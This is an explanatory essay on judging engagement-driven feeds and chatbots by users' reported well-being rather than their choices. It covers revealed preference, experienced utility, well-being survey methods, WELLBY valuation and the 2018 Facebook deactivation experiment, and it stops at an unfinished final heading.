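# Judging engagement-driven influence by people's well-being instead of their choices

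## Why judge influence by well-being instead of by choice?

Companies design or train many social media feeds, video apps and AI chatbots to get people to spend more time on them, click more, send more messages and return more often. Engagement-driven influence is the effect that such systems have on what people do. Whether this influence leaves people better or worse off is a question for welfare economics, which compares how well people fare under different arrangements. Economists have mostly answered such questions by looking at what people choose. An older approach, revived since the 1990s, uses people's reports of how they feel and how satisfied they are with their lives.

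Suppose a user scrolls a feed every evening and would want $100 to stop for a month. That price is ordinary: *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a survey of Americans in which the median Facebook user wanted $99 to give up the service for a month. But she has occasionally gone a month without the feed, and she says she felt better in those months. Her habit and her price suggest that the feed is worth a good deal to her, while her account of the months without it suggests that she would be better off dropping it. Which of these facts shows whether the feed benefits her?

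### Reading welfare from choice

The traditional answer is that how she spends her evenings and her price are enough to show whether the feed is good for her. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) sets out the premises behind this answer. Each person is the best judge of her own well-being, a single stable set of preferences governs her judgements, and she chooses what she judges will benefit her most. If these premises hold, an economist can learn what is better for her by watching what she chooses. If she picks the feed over a book, the feed is better for her. The value that an economist infers in this way is the option's decision utility. An option has high decision utility if people give up a lot to get it, whether or not they enjoy it.

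The benefit a person gets from something can be measured in money. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most she would pay to have it, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which she would give it up. Consumer surplus is the value she gets beyond what she pays, so a concert that is worth $80 to her and costs $50 yields a surplus of $30. A free feed has no price to subtract, so her whole valuation counts as surplus, which is $100 a month when measured by her WTA. Adding up these surpluses over millions of users gives very large estimates of the benefit from free online services.

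In standard theory, WTP and WTA should be about equal. In experiments with coffee mugs and similar goods, WTA is often about twice WTP. For Facebook, it was about twenty times WTP in Sunstein's survey, where the median user would pay $5 a month to use the service but would have to be paid $99 a month to stop. So even someone who trusts choices completely has to decide which of the two amounts is the user's valuation.

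### When the system has shaped the choice

A deeper problem is that judging influence by choice is circular. A shopper's preference for pears over apples is evidence about pears because it didn't come from the grocer's efforts to sell more of them. But a feed's operator tries different rankings on different users, keeps the ones that raise use, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, heavy use is what the process selected for, so the operator can't cite it as proof that users benefit. The user's $100 has the same defect, because it would rise whether the feed became more useful to her or the habit became harder to break.

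If the feed's influence would have produced much the same choices whether it did her good or harm, we cannot use those choices to judge which it did. This does not show that the feed harms her. People pick up tastes for coffee or cricket from parents, friends and advertisers, and are often glad of it. Decisions that the system had little chance to affect keep their usual weight as evidence.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, she goes on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Her welfare is what the reflective self gets out of the session. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, and each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability p.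 On average, she therefore sees 1/(1 − q) posts that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that she does not.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the evidence. Let q be 0.9 and p be 0.5, so that she sees ten posts she wants and one she does not. Suppose each wanted post leaves her half a unit better off than whatever else she would be doing, and each unwanted post leaves her one unit worse off. A session of 11 posts then leaves her 4 units better off. Now let the average session grow to 14 posts. If the material got better, so that she sees 13 posts she wants and still only one she does not, her gain rises to 5.5. If the material got stickier instead, raising p to 0.8, her gain falls to 1. An operator who looks at session length sees 14 posts in both cases. If p rises further, to 0.9, a visit leaves her worse off than not visiting. The reflective self also decides whether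 to open the app at all, so she uses the app more and more until that point and then quits entirely.

The model assumes that the reflective self represents the user, which someone could dispute. But the problem with judging by choice does not depend on divided selves. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that economists cannot tell from choices alone which situations are better for people, however much data there is and however rational the people are, because well-being may depend on the options a person had as well as the one she took. Someone may rationally take candy when offered candy and an apple, yet be happier when only an apple is available, because she finds it painful to have candy within reach. Her choice of candy does not show how she would fare without the temptation. Asking her to choose between the two situations may not help either, because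 some people feel weak when they lock a temptation away and so never do it, though they would be glad to find it gone. Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can safely assume that untaken options do not matter for most goods, but that assumption looks much less safe for a feed that is always in the user's pocket.

Economists who accept that people err usually keep choice as the standard but discard the choices that people made in error. Identifying those choices is hard. Bernheim and Taubinsky warn of a "circularity trap", in which an error is a choice that goes against true preferences, and true preferences are whatever error-free choices reveal. To avoid it, they discard a choice only if the person would choose differently under another menu or presentation, and only if she misunderstood her options in the first case but not in the second. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel,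 2008) supplies a criterion for the choices that remain. Roughly, one option is better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available. This approach may be too cautious to be useful for the feed user. Suppose that she opens the feed at nine every evening, but at noon she would gladly sign up for a block on it. Unless she misunderstands something definite, such as how long she will stay, neither choice counts as an error, and the criterion does not rank an evening with the feed against one without it. An analyst can get a ranking by discarding the nine o'clock choice as weakness of will, but only by deciding which of her choices reflects what she really wants, and it is far from clear who is entitled to decide that.

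### Asking people how they are

Subjective well-being (SWB) is people's own reports of their feelings and of how their lives are going. Odermatt and Stutzer (2018), in *Subjective Well-Being and Public Policy*, use the term for two kinds of measures. The first kind covers feelings such as joy, fear and sorrow. When researchers collect these reports moment by moment, they are trying to measure experienced utility, the quality of the experience that an option brings. The second kind asks for an evaluation, most often of life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgement of her life on a survey scale. The two can diverge, since a new parent may have a wretched week and still rate her life highly. When the feed user says that she felt better in the months without the feed, she is reporting her feelings, and she might have given her life the same score throughout.

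Users' reports of their own mood are useful because researchers don't have to infer them from use. An operator who optimizes a feed for time spent does not thereby optimize what users say about their mood in a survey, so researchers can see when use rises while reported mood stays flat or falls.

Research on smoking shows how much well-being data can add. A smoking ban discourages smokers with firm self-control as well as those with little, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in smoking whether the ban hurt smokers by restricting them or helped them by removing a temptation. Odermatt and Stutzer describe their earlier analysis of life satisfaction in 40 countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, when bans and price increases came at different times in different places. On average, the bans had no detectable effect on life satisfaction, while higher cigarette prices were associated with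 lower life satisfaction among smokers. But likely smokers who had tried and failed to quit were more satisfied under bans, though not under higher prices. Cigarette sales data could not have revealed this pattern. However, the study was not a randomized experiment, and a failed attempt to quit is only a rough sign of weak self-control.

The idea behind these measures is older than the idea of judging by choice. For Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, utility meant pleasure and pain, and nineteenth-century economists kept that meaning. One of them, Francis Edgeworth, imagined an instrument for measuring pleasure, the hedonimeter. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) traces how two arguments led economists to abandon this meaning. The first was that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The second was that nobody needs to, because rational people who want pleasant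 experiences will choose the things that bring them. Utility became a ranking that economists inferred from behaviour, under the name of revealed preference, while psychologists went on measuring happiness.

Kahneman and colleagues answered both arguments. They pointed out that loudness and warmth are as private as pleasure, yet psychologists measure them well enough, because people's reports vary with the physical stimulus in similar ways. To counter the claim that choices already contain the information, they described a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One of them gives him a painful shock, but he forgets it every time, so the next morning he is indifferent between the two. The toasters have equal decision utility even though their experienced utility differs. The same paper describes experiments in which people with ordinary memories made a milder version of this mistake.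 In *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored basing economic appraisal on experience itself, because people forecast their own feelings badly. People underestimate how far they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are attending to.

The feed user is a stranger case than the man with the toasters. She remembers the better months, and she still wants $100.

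She may have a good reason. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a vegan who fries her vegetables in olive oil. She thinks they taste better in butter, but she believes it is wrong to eat animal products. She is also so forgetful that guilt wouldn't spoil the meal if she used butter. Butter would therefore bring her more experienced utility, but she still wants the olive oil, and she isn't making a mistake. Similarly, a user might accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with her sister, and a measure of mood would capture the worse mood but miss what she gained. Kahneman and colleagues had allowed for such cases by proposing experienced utility only where a separate value judgement has already established that experience is what matters.

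### What the well-being standard has to prove

The case for judging engagement-driven influence by well-being rests on two claims. The first is that when a system has shaped people's choices, their reports of how they feel and how satisfied they are track their welfare more reliably than the choices do, even after an economist has corrected the choices for errors. This would be false if the influence also distorted the reports, or if the reports left out too much of what people care about. The second claim is that judging by well-being is less paternalistic, because an analyst who corrects choices must decide which ones to ignore, while an analyst who asks people how they are takes their word for it. This is also open to doubt, since someone still has to choose the question and decide what follows when people's answers and behaviour disagree. The two claims need separate tests, because having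 a more reliable measure of people's welfare doesn't give anyone the right to override their choices.

Harm also differs from manipulation, though complaints about social media often conflate the two. Manipulation concerns the means of influence, such as whether it bypassed a person's judgement by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and a host who takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills the bowl. The guest may well end up worse off, but nobody has manipulated him. The platform in their model resembles the host, because its operator wants only to make users happy but can make them less happy by trusting the engagement figures. Manipulation can also occur without harm. A fitness app might invent a rival to get a user out running, and she might end up healthier and more cheerful,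 but the company would still have deceived her. Surveys of well-being can provide evidence of harm, but to establish manipulation, an investigator has to look at how the system works and what its makers knew.

Whether anyone should intervene is a separate question. Kahneman and colleagues wrote that their findings undermine one argument against paternalism, that people generally know what is good for them, but do not amount to an argument for it. The value of freedom and the danger that officials will abuse coercive power remain reasons for restraint even if people often choose badly. Odermatt and Stutzer likewise hold that overconsumption from weak willpower does not call for immediate government action, since people may look for ways to restrain themselves. The feed user, for example, could take her own reports seriously and delete the app. A regulator may also have grounds to act where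 nobody's well-being has fallen, if a company has lied to its users about what its product does.

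## How is well-being measured and turned into a verdict?

To find out whether the feed user was better off in the months without her feed, a researcher has to reduce thousands of passing moods to something like a single number. Kahneman and colleagues worked out when it is legitimate to simply add the moods up. Some current survey methods approximate that sum, while others deliberately measure something else.

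### Adding up moments

Moment utility is how good or bad a person feels at an instant, compared with a neutral point at which she feels neither. Kahneman and colleagues, who call it instant utility, likened the neutral point to water that feels neither hot nor cold. Which water feels that way depends on where the hand has just been, but the neutral sensation itself is constant. Total utility is the sum of moment utility over an episode. If u(t) is moment utility at time t, an episode of length T has total utility

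U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

which is the area under a graph of her feelings against time.

Suppose the feed user rates her feelings every minute on a scale where 0 is neutral. During an hour on the feed, she rates each of the first 50 minutes a 4. Then she watches some very funny videos and rates each of the last 10 minutes an 8. Her total is 50 × 4 + 10 × 8 = 280. She rates every minute of an hour with a book a 5, for a total of 300, so the reading hour is slightly better.

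This sum depends on four assumptions. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode must leave its total unchanged, and improving any moment must never lower the total. The most important assumption is separability, which means that if one episode is better than another, it stays better whatever comes before or after it. Kahneman and colleagues proved that anyone who accepts these three assumptions must rank episodes by an integral of the ratings over time, though the ratings may need rescaling first, since an 8 may not feel twice as good as a 4. Adding up the raw ratings also requires assuming that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in feeling.

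The rescaling could change the result here. Reading ranks higher if we take the 4 and the 5 at face value, unless a minute at 8 is worth more than two minutes at 5. Someone who would give up three minutes of contented reading for one minute of helpless laughter should therefore rank the feed hour higher.

Another problem is that the total rises whenever she spends more time above neutral. If the feed keeps her for 75 minutes, with 65 of them at 4, her total is 340, which is more than for the hour of reading. But she would have spent the extra 15 minutes on something else, and if she had kept reading, her total would have been 375. A fair comparison therefore covers equal periods of her life, which matters a lot when the system under study is designed to lengthen sessions.

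### Objections to the sum

In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) argues against separability, the assumption that the order of experiences doesn't affect their total value, with the example of John, who plays football and drinks a beer. If he drinks the beer after the game, he rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks it first, he rates the beer 5 and the game −3, because he is running around on a full stomach, for a total of 2.

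Kahneman and colleagues replied to this kind of case by distinguishing the order of events from the order of feelings. They agreed that the order of events matters, since the appeal of a strenuous afternoon walk depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. But they assumed that the order of feelings doesn't matter once John's ratings include any effect the order of events had on him. Mitrouchev recounts a thought experiment that Kahneman later used to defend this view, in which a man has two pleasant experiences, one much stronger than the other, and then suddenly dies. Kahneman saw no compelling reason to care which came first if all we know is how strong each pleasure was. Someone who thinks a life that gets better is preferable to one that gets worse, even when both contain the same moments, will disagree.

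Even if the reply succeeds, the football case causes trouble in practice. A researcher cannot rate an hour on the feed once and apply that rating to every other evening. If late scrolling keeps the user from sleeping enough, she feels the effects the next day, when she is not on the feed. Mitrouchev suggests limiting separability to episodes that are far enough apart not to affect each other. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) similarly argues that the theory needs episodes that are fully independent of whatever surrounds them, and that these may be hard to find. Checking a phone all day is far from independent in this sense, which is a good reason to compare weeks or months of people's lives rather than single sessions.

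The integral also gives every moment the same weight, whenever it occurs, a property called time neutrality. Kahneman and colleagues defended it by arguing that tomorrow's hangover looks small to a person choosing today, whereas the total utility of an episode does not depend on when anyone assesses it. Discounting later moments would favour pleasures that cause harm later, which include many self-destructive habits.

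Mitrouchev objects that people may have their own reasons for giving some moments more weight than others. A man who hates getting up for work and loves playing with his cat in the evening may care more about his evenings than his ratings imply. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a preference based only on dates is irrational. He imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, and would therefore choose agony on Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. Mitrouchev wonders whether people always need a reason for such preferences. But the man with the cat presumably values his evenings because of the cat rather than the time of day, so his case counts against the idea that only feelings matter and does little to undermine weighting moments equally.

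### What memory does to the sum

Kahneman and colleagues found that the average of an episode's most intense moment and its last moments predicts people's overall rating of it quite well, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. How long the episode lasted made almost no difference. In one study, patients at a Toronto hospital reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and rated the whole procedure afterwards. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average but only 0.03 with duration, although some procedures lasted much longer than others.

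People also base choices on these memories. In another experiment, 32 participants held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. They held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to 15°C. The longer trial involved all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. Yet when participants had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, including 17 of the 21 whose pain had clearly eased towards the end.

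The same rule reverses the ranking of the feed and the book. The feed hour peaked and ended at 8, and the reading hour peaked and ended at 5, so the user remembers them as an 8 and a 5. If she goes by memory, she will choose the worse hour and pick up her phone tomorrow. However, this applies the rule beyond the evidence, because the experiments used short episodes in which people sat passively through something that was either pleasant or unpleasant from start to finish. An hour of scrolling is longer and more active, and its moods are more mixed.

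Kahneman and colleagues treated the remembered score as a mistake, but Kahneman later came to doubt this. In a 2018 interview that Mitrouchev quotes, he said that people care less about being happy from moment to moment than about being satisfied with the story they tell about their lives. Kahneman and Sugden had already raised the possibility that a life is more like a photograph album than a home movie, so that what matters is a person's stock of good memories. Mitrouchev concludes that if memories are what count, and people already choose by their memories, economists may as well go back to judging welfare by choice.

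That conclusion seems too quick. The participants in the cold-water experiment didn't choose the longer trial to gain a fond memory. Kahneman and colleagues found that people who saw descriptions of a shorter and a longer trial side by side almost always picked the shorter one, which suggests that the participants who chose more pain made a mistake by their own standards. The value of a happy memory lies largely in the later moments when someone enjoys it, and the sum already includes those moments.

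### The survey instruments

No one can record a person's feelings every minute for a month, so researchers use samples and summaries.

In experience sampling, a phone or beeper prompts people at random moments with a question such as "How happy do you feel right now?" Because the timing is random, long stretches of feeling attract more prompts than short ones, and the average approximates the integral without relying on memory. During the feed hour, five out of six prompts would arrive when the user feels 4, and the sixth when she feels 8. The average is about 4.7, compared with 5 for the book. But a handful of prompts could easily miss the funny videos, and people may ignore prompts when they are most absorbed. Kahneman and colleagues noted that giving running reports had little or no effect on how people later rated the whole episode, which eases the worry that frequent questions distort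 the experience they measure.

The day reconstruction method is less intrusive. Respondents divide the previous day into episodes, note when each one began and ended, and rate how happy, tense or tired they felt during it. Researchers can then weight each rating by how long the episode lasted. But the ratings still come from memory, so people may rate an hour of scrolling that ended in laughter as happier than it felt at the time.

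Researchers can also use such diaries to calculate the U-index. USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where one of the method's inventors works, describes it as the percentage of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. A moment counts as unpleasant if the strongest emotion in it is negative. Someone who is awake for 16 hours and spends 4 of them mainly anxious or angry scores 25 percent. The index only requires each person to rank her own emotions, so it does not depend on whether one person's rating of 4 equals another's. However, it counts mild irritation as much as despair, and it would not rise if a feed turned cheerful evenings into flat ones.

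Trials that last a month often rely on questions about the past four weeks, such as "How much of the time did you feel lonely?" These questions are inexpensive to ask, and they can detect effects on sleep or friendships that occur long after someone puts the phone away. But four weeks are hard to recall accurately, and a bad morning may affect the answer. Kahneman and colleagues suggested one remedy for biases of this kind, asking separately how long an experience lasted and how good it was on average, then multiplying the two.

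Researchers measure life satisfaction by asking people to judge their lives as a whole, rather than by adding up their feelings from moment to moment. A common question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. Researchers may also ask how far people agree with statements such as "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), a technical review for the British finance ministry, explains that many analysts prefer life satisfaction to momentary measures because people's answers combine their emotions with a judgement of how their lives measure up to their goals. The feed user can therefore count keeping up with her sister as a benefit, even if it puts her in a bad mood. But a feed is a small part of most people's lives, so changing it may not affect their overall judgement much.

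Many studies combine several questions into an index. Researchers reverse the negative items so that a higher score is always better, express each item in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely people's scores are spread, and take the average. This reduces random error and stops them from reporting only the item with the most striking result. But an index can also hide opposite effects. If a chatbot raised life satisfaction by 0.2 SD and lowered daily mood by 0.2 SD, an index that weighted the two equally would show no change, and readers would not see the two effects unless the researchers also reported them separately.

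### Comparing people with and without the influence

None of these scores shows what a feed has done to anyone. Heavy users may be unhappy because they scroll, or they may scroll because they are unhappy. Researchers get around this by letting chance decide who is exposed to the influence, so that the two groups are alike on average in everything else. They then compute

effect = (average of the exposed group − average of the unexposed group) ÷ SD

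If exposed users average 6.8 on a life-satisfaction scale, unexposed users average 7.0, and the standard deviation (SD) is 2, the effect is −0.1 SD. With bell-shaped scores, that would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.2 SD either way, so a trial that small could easily miss the effect. With 800 people in each group, the margin falls to about 0.1 SD. Adjusting for how people felt beforehand can also reduce it.

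The meaning of the result depends on what the unexposed group gets instead. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those users lost the ranking algorithm, but they also lost their friends' posts, their groups and a source of news. They spent more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. A trial of this kind tests the effect of access to the whole product, compared with whatever replaces it. HM Treasury's discussion paper mentions the more general problem that a randomized trial can show that an intervention worked without showing which part of it made the difference.

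To test the influence itself, researchers have to let people keep using the product and vary its design. They might show half of a feed's users posts in chronological order and the other half posts in the order the operator expects to hold their attention. With a chatbot, they might compare a flattering persona with a plain one on the same underlying model.

Trials that take an app away and trials that change its ranking can give opposite answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users' life satisfaction averages 6.8 without an app, 7.2 with the app when posts appear in chronological order, and 7.0 with the app when its ranking maximizes engagement. Researchers who take the app away will find that it was doing people good, since satisfaction falls from 7.0 to 6.8. Researchers who switch the ranking to chronological order will find that engagement-driven influence was doing them harm,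 since satisfaction rises from 7.0 to 7.2. The company could truthfully cite the first result, and a critic the second. An app could also make people miserable without its ranking being to blame, for example if their friends' holiday photographs upset them in any order.

Design trials have no neutral ranking to use as a baseline. Showing posts in order of time favours whoever posts most often, so a trial can only show that one design is better or worse than another. A trial can also miss a harm by holding its cause fixed. If an engagement-maximizing feed harms people by keeping them up for an extra half hour, limiting every session to 30 minutes will remove the harm the trial was meant to detect. In both kinds of trial, the participants' friends usually carry on as before, so the result may not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once.

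### Putting a price on well-being

A regulator may want to weigh an effect on well-being against costs in pounds or dollars. The usual method is to ask how much income would have the same effect:

money value = effect of the influence on SWB ÷ effect of one unit of income on SWB

Suppose a feed's ranking lowers life satisfaction by 0.1 points, and an extra £1,000 a year raises it by 0.02 points. The harm is then equivalent to losing £5,000 a year. If £1,000 really raises life satisfaction by only 0.01 points, the same harm is equivalent to losing £10,000 a year.

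This sensitivity is the method's main weakness. The method divides by the effect of income on reported well-being, and because that effect is small and researchers disagree about its size, the answers are large and uncertain. HM Treasury's discussion paper collects estimates of the effect on life satisfaction. They are coefficients on the logarithm of income, because an extra £1,000 matters less to someone who is already rich. The coefficient was 0.13 in a study that followed British adults between the ages of 34 and 42, 0.35 to 0.50 for large Swedish lottery wins in the long run, about 1.7 for small British wins in the short run, and about 2 in an experiment that had people trade income against life satisfaction. For someone who earns £28,000, these coefficients imply that a loss of 0.1 points of life satisfaction for a year is worth between about £1,400 and £21,500.

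Most estimates of the effect of income are also correlational. Happier people go on to earn more, so part of the apparent effect of income on happiness is an effect of happiness on income. This overstates the effect of income and so understates the money value of well-being. Lottery wins avoid this problem because winners are chosen at random, but winners give up nothing for the extra income, and a windfall may not feel like a pay rise. Low estimates of the effect of income produce values that are hard to believe. With a coefficient of 0.35, one point of life satisfaction for one year is worth about £80,000, more than the £70,000 or so that the British government then assigned to a year of life. Early applications of the method valued a trip to the cinema at around £50. Such figures may mean that the method is faulty, or that money does little for people's satisfaction with their lives, in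 which case a huge sum may correspond to a modest harm.

British officials avoid the calculation by using a standard price for a WELLBY, or well-being year, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. Like Kahneman's measure, the WELLBY multiplies intensity by time, but it uses a different kind of rating. It similarly assumes that the steps on its scale are equal, which some researchers dispute. The discussion paper recommended a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. A London School of Economics briefing on work by Isaac Parkes, who proposes an equivalent unit for children, values a WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices. At £13,000, a change to a feed that raised life satisfaction by 0.1 points for four weeks would be worth £100 per user, or £10 million if it reached 100,000 people.

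HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the government's manual for assessing the costs and benefits of its proposals, includes the WELLBY among its methods. Analysts ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, then estimate statistically how much a park or a spell of unemployment contributes, rather than asking people to judge the effect themselves. The WELLBY counts every point of life satisfaction equally, so a fall of 0.7 for one person weighs the same as a fall of 0.1 for each of seven people. If a feed slightly pleased most of its users and badly hurt a few, the total could be zero.

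An analyst who converts WELLBYs into pounds at the standard price relies on hypothetical choices, even if she measured the harm without them. The lower end of the price range matches the value the government already places on a year of good health, which comes from surveys of what people say they would pay. The upper end comes from estimates of what they would pay for greater life satisfaction. The same Green Book warns that answers to such surveys are often biased or inconsistent. She needs no price to compare two feed designs that cost the same to run, because she can leave the result in WELLBYs.

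## What happened when people were paid to leave social media?

In the autumn of 2018, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would need to give up the service for four weeks. They paid some of those users to leave, and later asked everyone about their well-being during those weeks. This makes it possible to judge the same month by both standards. Leaving made people worse off judged by the prices they had named, but better off judged by the well-being they reported.

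### The 2018 Facebook experiment

The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements that offered $30 for a study of internet browsing and did not hint that anyone would have to give anything up. They accepted people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day. Participants named the price they would accept to stay off Facebook for four weeks instead of 24 hours. Because everyone had to deactivate their account for at least 24 hours, the price measured what Facebook was worth to them, excluding the nuisance of switching it off.

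To get honest prices, the researchers told participants that a computer had already generated an offer, then asked for the smallest amount they would accept to leave Facebook. If the offer was higher than a participant's answer, she would leave and receive the full offer. If it was lower, she would carry on as usual. Suppose the least she would really accept is $60. If she asks for $90, she gains nothing when the offer is $102, since she would have received $102 anyway, and she misses a deal she wanted when the offer is $75. If she asks for $40, she may have to leave for only $50.

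The computer offered $102 to about a third of participants and nothing to almost all the rest. Allcott and colleagues measured the effects of leaving among the 1,661 people (61 percent) who were willing to leave Facebook for less than $102. Of these, 580 got the $102 offer and were supposed to leave, while 1,081 got no offer and stayed. The offers were random, so the two groups valued Facebook about equally beforehand.

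The researchers chose $102 as the cutoff because a pilot study had shown that many people ask for exactly $100. The feed user from the earlier sections, who wants $100, would have qualified. The well-being results exclude people who wanted more than $102. Among those included, the researchers detected no difference in the effect on well-being between people who wanted more money and people who wanted less. That is mildly reassuring, but a user who wants $95 may have little in common with one who wants $500.

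People paid to leave Facebook could still use Messenger, so they lost the feed and their groups but kept their private messages. The researchers checked these participants' profile pages about four times a day and found the accounts inactive more than 90 percent of the time. Fewer than 2 percent of all participants skipped the final survey, so the results do not depend much on assumptions about people who dropped out.

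### How the leavers felt

On an index of subjective well-being, the leavers finished 0.09 standard deviations (SD) above the stayers. If scores followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. Life satisfaction improved most, by 0.12 SD, followed by anxiety (0.10), depression (0.09) and happiness (0.08). All four results held up after correcting for the number of outcomes in the study. On the survey's life-satisfaction scale, which runs up to 21, the leavers scored 0.56 points higher than the stayers, who averaged 12.26. On its seven-point happiness scale, the leavers scored 0.12 points higher.

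Those questions asked people about the past four weeks. The researchers also sent everyone a daily text message with one of three questions: how happy they felt right now, which emotion best described the last ten minutes, or how lonely they were. Participants answered 92 percent of the messages. The leavers did slightly better on all three, by 0.01 to 0.06 SD, but the researchers could not distinguish any of these differences from zero.

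This is awkward for anyone who takes experienced utility as the standard, because the text messages are the study's closest approximation to adding up moments. The leavers may have felt better from hour to hour, but by too little for one question a day to detect. Or leaving may have changed how they remembered the month more than how they felt during it. Someone who is proud of having stayed off Facebook might rate those weeks highly without having felt better at the time. The estimates are too imprecise to tell these possibilities apart.

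Individual experiences also varied widely around the average. One participant told interviewers that she had been less stressed and had not missed Facebook at all. Another, who reported being somewhat introverted and spending a lot of time alone, felt cut off. On average, however, people with less offline social contact gained more from leaving, as did people who were unhappier at the start. Some psychologists had suggested that Facebook harms people who scroll passively and benefits those who post and comment, but Allcott and colleagues found no difference in how leaving affected the two groups' well-being.

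Before anyone left Facebook, heavy users reported lower well-being than light users. If the researchers had relied on that correlation instead of running an experiment, they would have estimated that an equivalent amount of use lowered well-being by about 0.23 SD, well over twice the effect the experiment found. Reverse causation or a third factor, such as low income, could explain the difference.

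Leaving also had a drawback that the well-being questions didn't measure. The leavers gained about an hour a day but spent 15 percent less time on news, and they didn't turn to newspapers or television instead. Their score on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD. The practical difference was small: on a quiz about recent events, stayers scored 7.26 out of 10 and leavers scored 0.14 lower. But a user's wish to be well informed, like a wish to keep up with a sister, may raise the payment she would require to leave without affecting her mood. The leavers' political views also became less polarized, by 0.16 SD on an index. That may be good for the country, but it probably wouldn't affect either measure of an individual user's welfare.

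### What they did afterwards

About 80 percent of the leavers said deactivating had been at least somewhat good for them, and the most common answer was the most favourable option. But they were slightly more inclined than the stayers to think that people would miss Facebook if they used it less. Their answers to both questions also varied more than the stayers' did. A month away seems to have left people with stronger opinions, though not all in the same direction.

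If the leavers thought leaving was good for them, we would expect them to stay away afterward, and to some extent they did. The stayers planned to cut their use by 22 percent after the study, and the leavers planned to cut theirs by a further 21 percent. A month later, the leavers reported spending 12 minutes a day less on the Facebook app than the stayers, who averaged 53 minutes. But some of that gap may come from how people reported their use. Among iPhone users who read the figure off their phone's log, the gap was only 8 percent and could have been due to chance.

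The researchers could observe directly whether accounts were deactivated. One week after the experiment, 11 percent of leavers' accounts were still inactive, compared with 3 percent of stayers' accounts. After nine weeks, the figures were 5 percent and 2.5 percent. So the leavers' choices shifted toward staying off, in line with their well-being reports, but nearly all of them went back.

### Three prices

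Allcott and colleagues asked participants three times how much they would need to be paid to leave social media. On 11 October, all participants named a price for weeks 1 to 4. The researchers then told them what they had been offered for those weeks and immediately asked for a price for weeks 5 to 8. On 8 November, when those who left had been away for four weeks, everyone priced weeks 5 to 8 again.

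The median first price was $100 across 2,743 participants, and almost a fifth wanted more than $500. The mean was $203 when amounts above $1,000 were counted as $1,000. It fell to $180 after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American Facebook users. Multiplying $180 by an estimated 172 million users gives a consumer surplus of $31 billion for four weeks of Facebook.

Everyone in the group that left Facebook had named a first price below $102, but their second prices averaged $103, even with amounts above $170 counted as $170. The stayers' prices did not jump like this. The jump may partly be because the leavers were now pricing a second month on top of the first. Some of them wrote that eight weeks away would require much more elaborate arrangements for keeping in touch with friends and colleagues. Their comments also suggested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to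 drift towards a number they have just seen, as they had just learned that they would earn $102 for four weeks without Facebook. The researchers drew no conclusion about welfare from the jump.

They relied instead on the change between the second and third prices. Both concern the same four weeks, so they should be equal unless something happened in between that people had not foreseen. For the stayers, that something may have been Thanksgiving. Their price rose, and some said they were less willing to be off Facebook over the holiday. The leavers' price fell despite the holiday. The effect of having been away is then

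effect = (change in leavers' price) − (change in stayers' price)

which comes to −$14 if prices are capped at $170 and −$18 if they are capped at $1,000. Either way, it is about 14 percent of the leavers' average second price.

The calculation measures only changes that people didn't expect. Someone who knew in advance that a month away would weaken her Facebook habit would have named a lower second price, and her third price would have matched it. A fall from the second price to the third therefore suggests that the leavers either learned something about life without Facebook or had shown projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely future tastes will resemble present ones. Anchoring could have inflated the result. If the influence of the $102 faded over four weeks, some of the fall was the price returning to where it would otherwise have been, and the true effect of being away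 was smaller than 14 percent.

### Two readings of the prices

Allcott and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, the prices support the usual calculation of consumer surplus, because the leavers had a month to discover that they could do without Facebook and still wanted most of the money. Taking 14 percent off $31 billion leaves about $27 billion. In the second, the results show why such calculations are problematic, because people's prices change with four weeks of experience and even with a number on a screen.

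The authors do not choose between these readings or say whether prices or well-being reports should have priority. They cite research suggesting that subjective well-being leaves out some of what people are trying to achieve when they decide, and other research showing that people's monetary valuations are easy to manipulate. They are also unsure whether a price from before or after the break is the better guide, since habit and experience can affect either one.

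Their caution seems right, but the 14 percent drop in the amount leavers asked for does rule out one simple explanation, that they cared only about their well-being and had wanted money only because they wrongly expected to be miserable without Facebook. If that were so, a month of feeling better should have made them willing to leave for nothing.

### What the gain was worth in dollars

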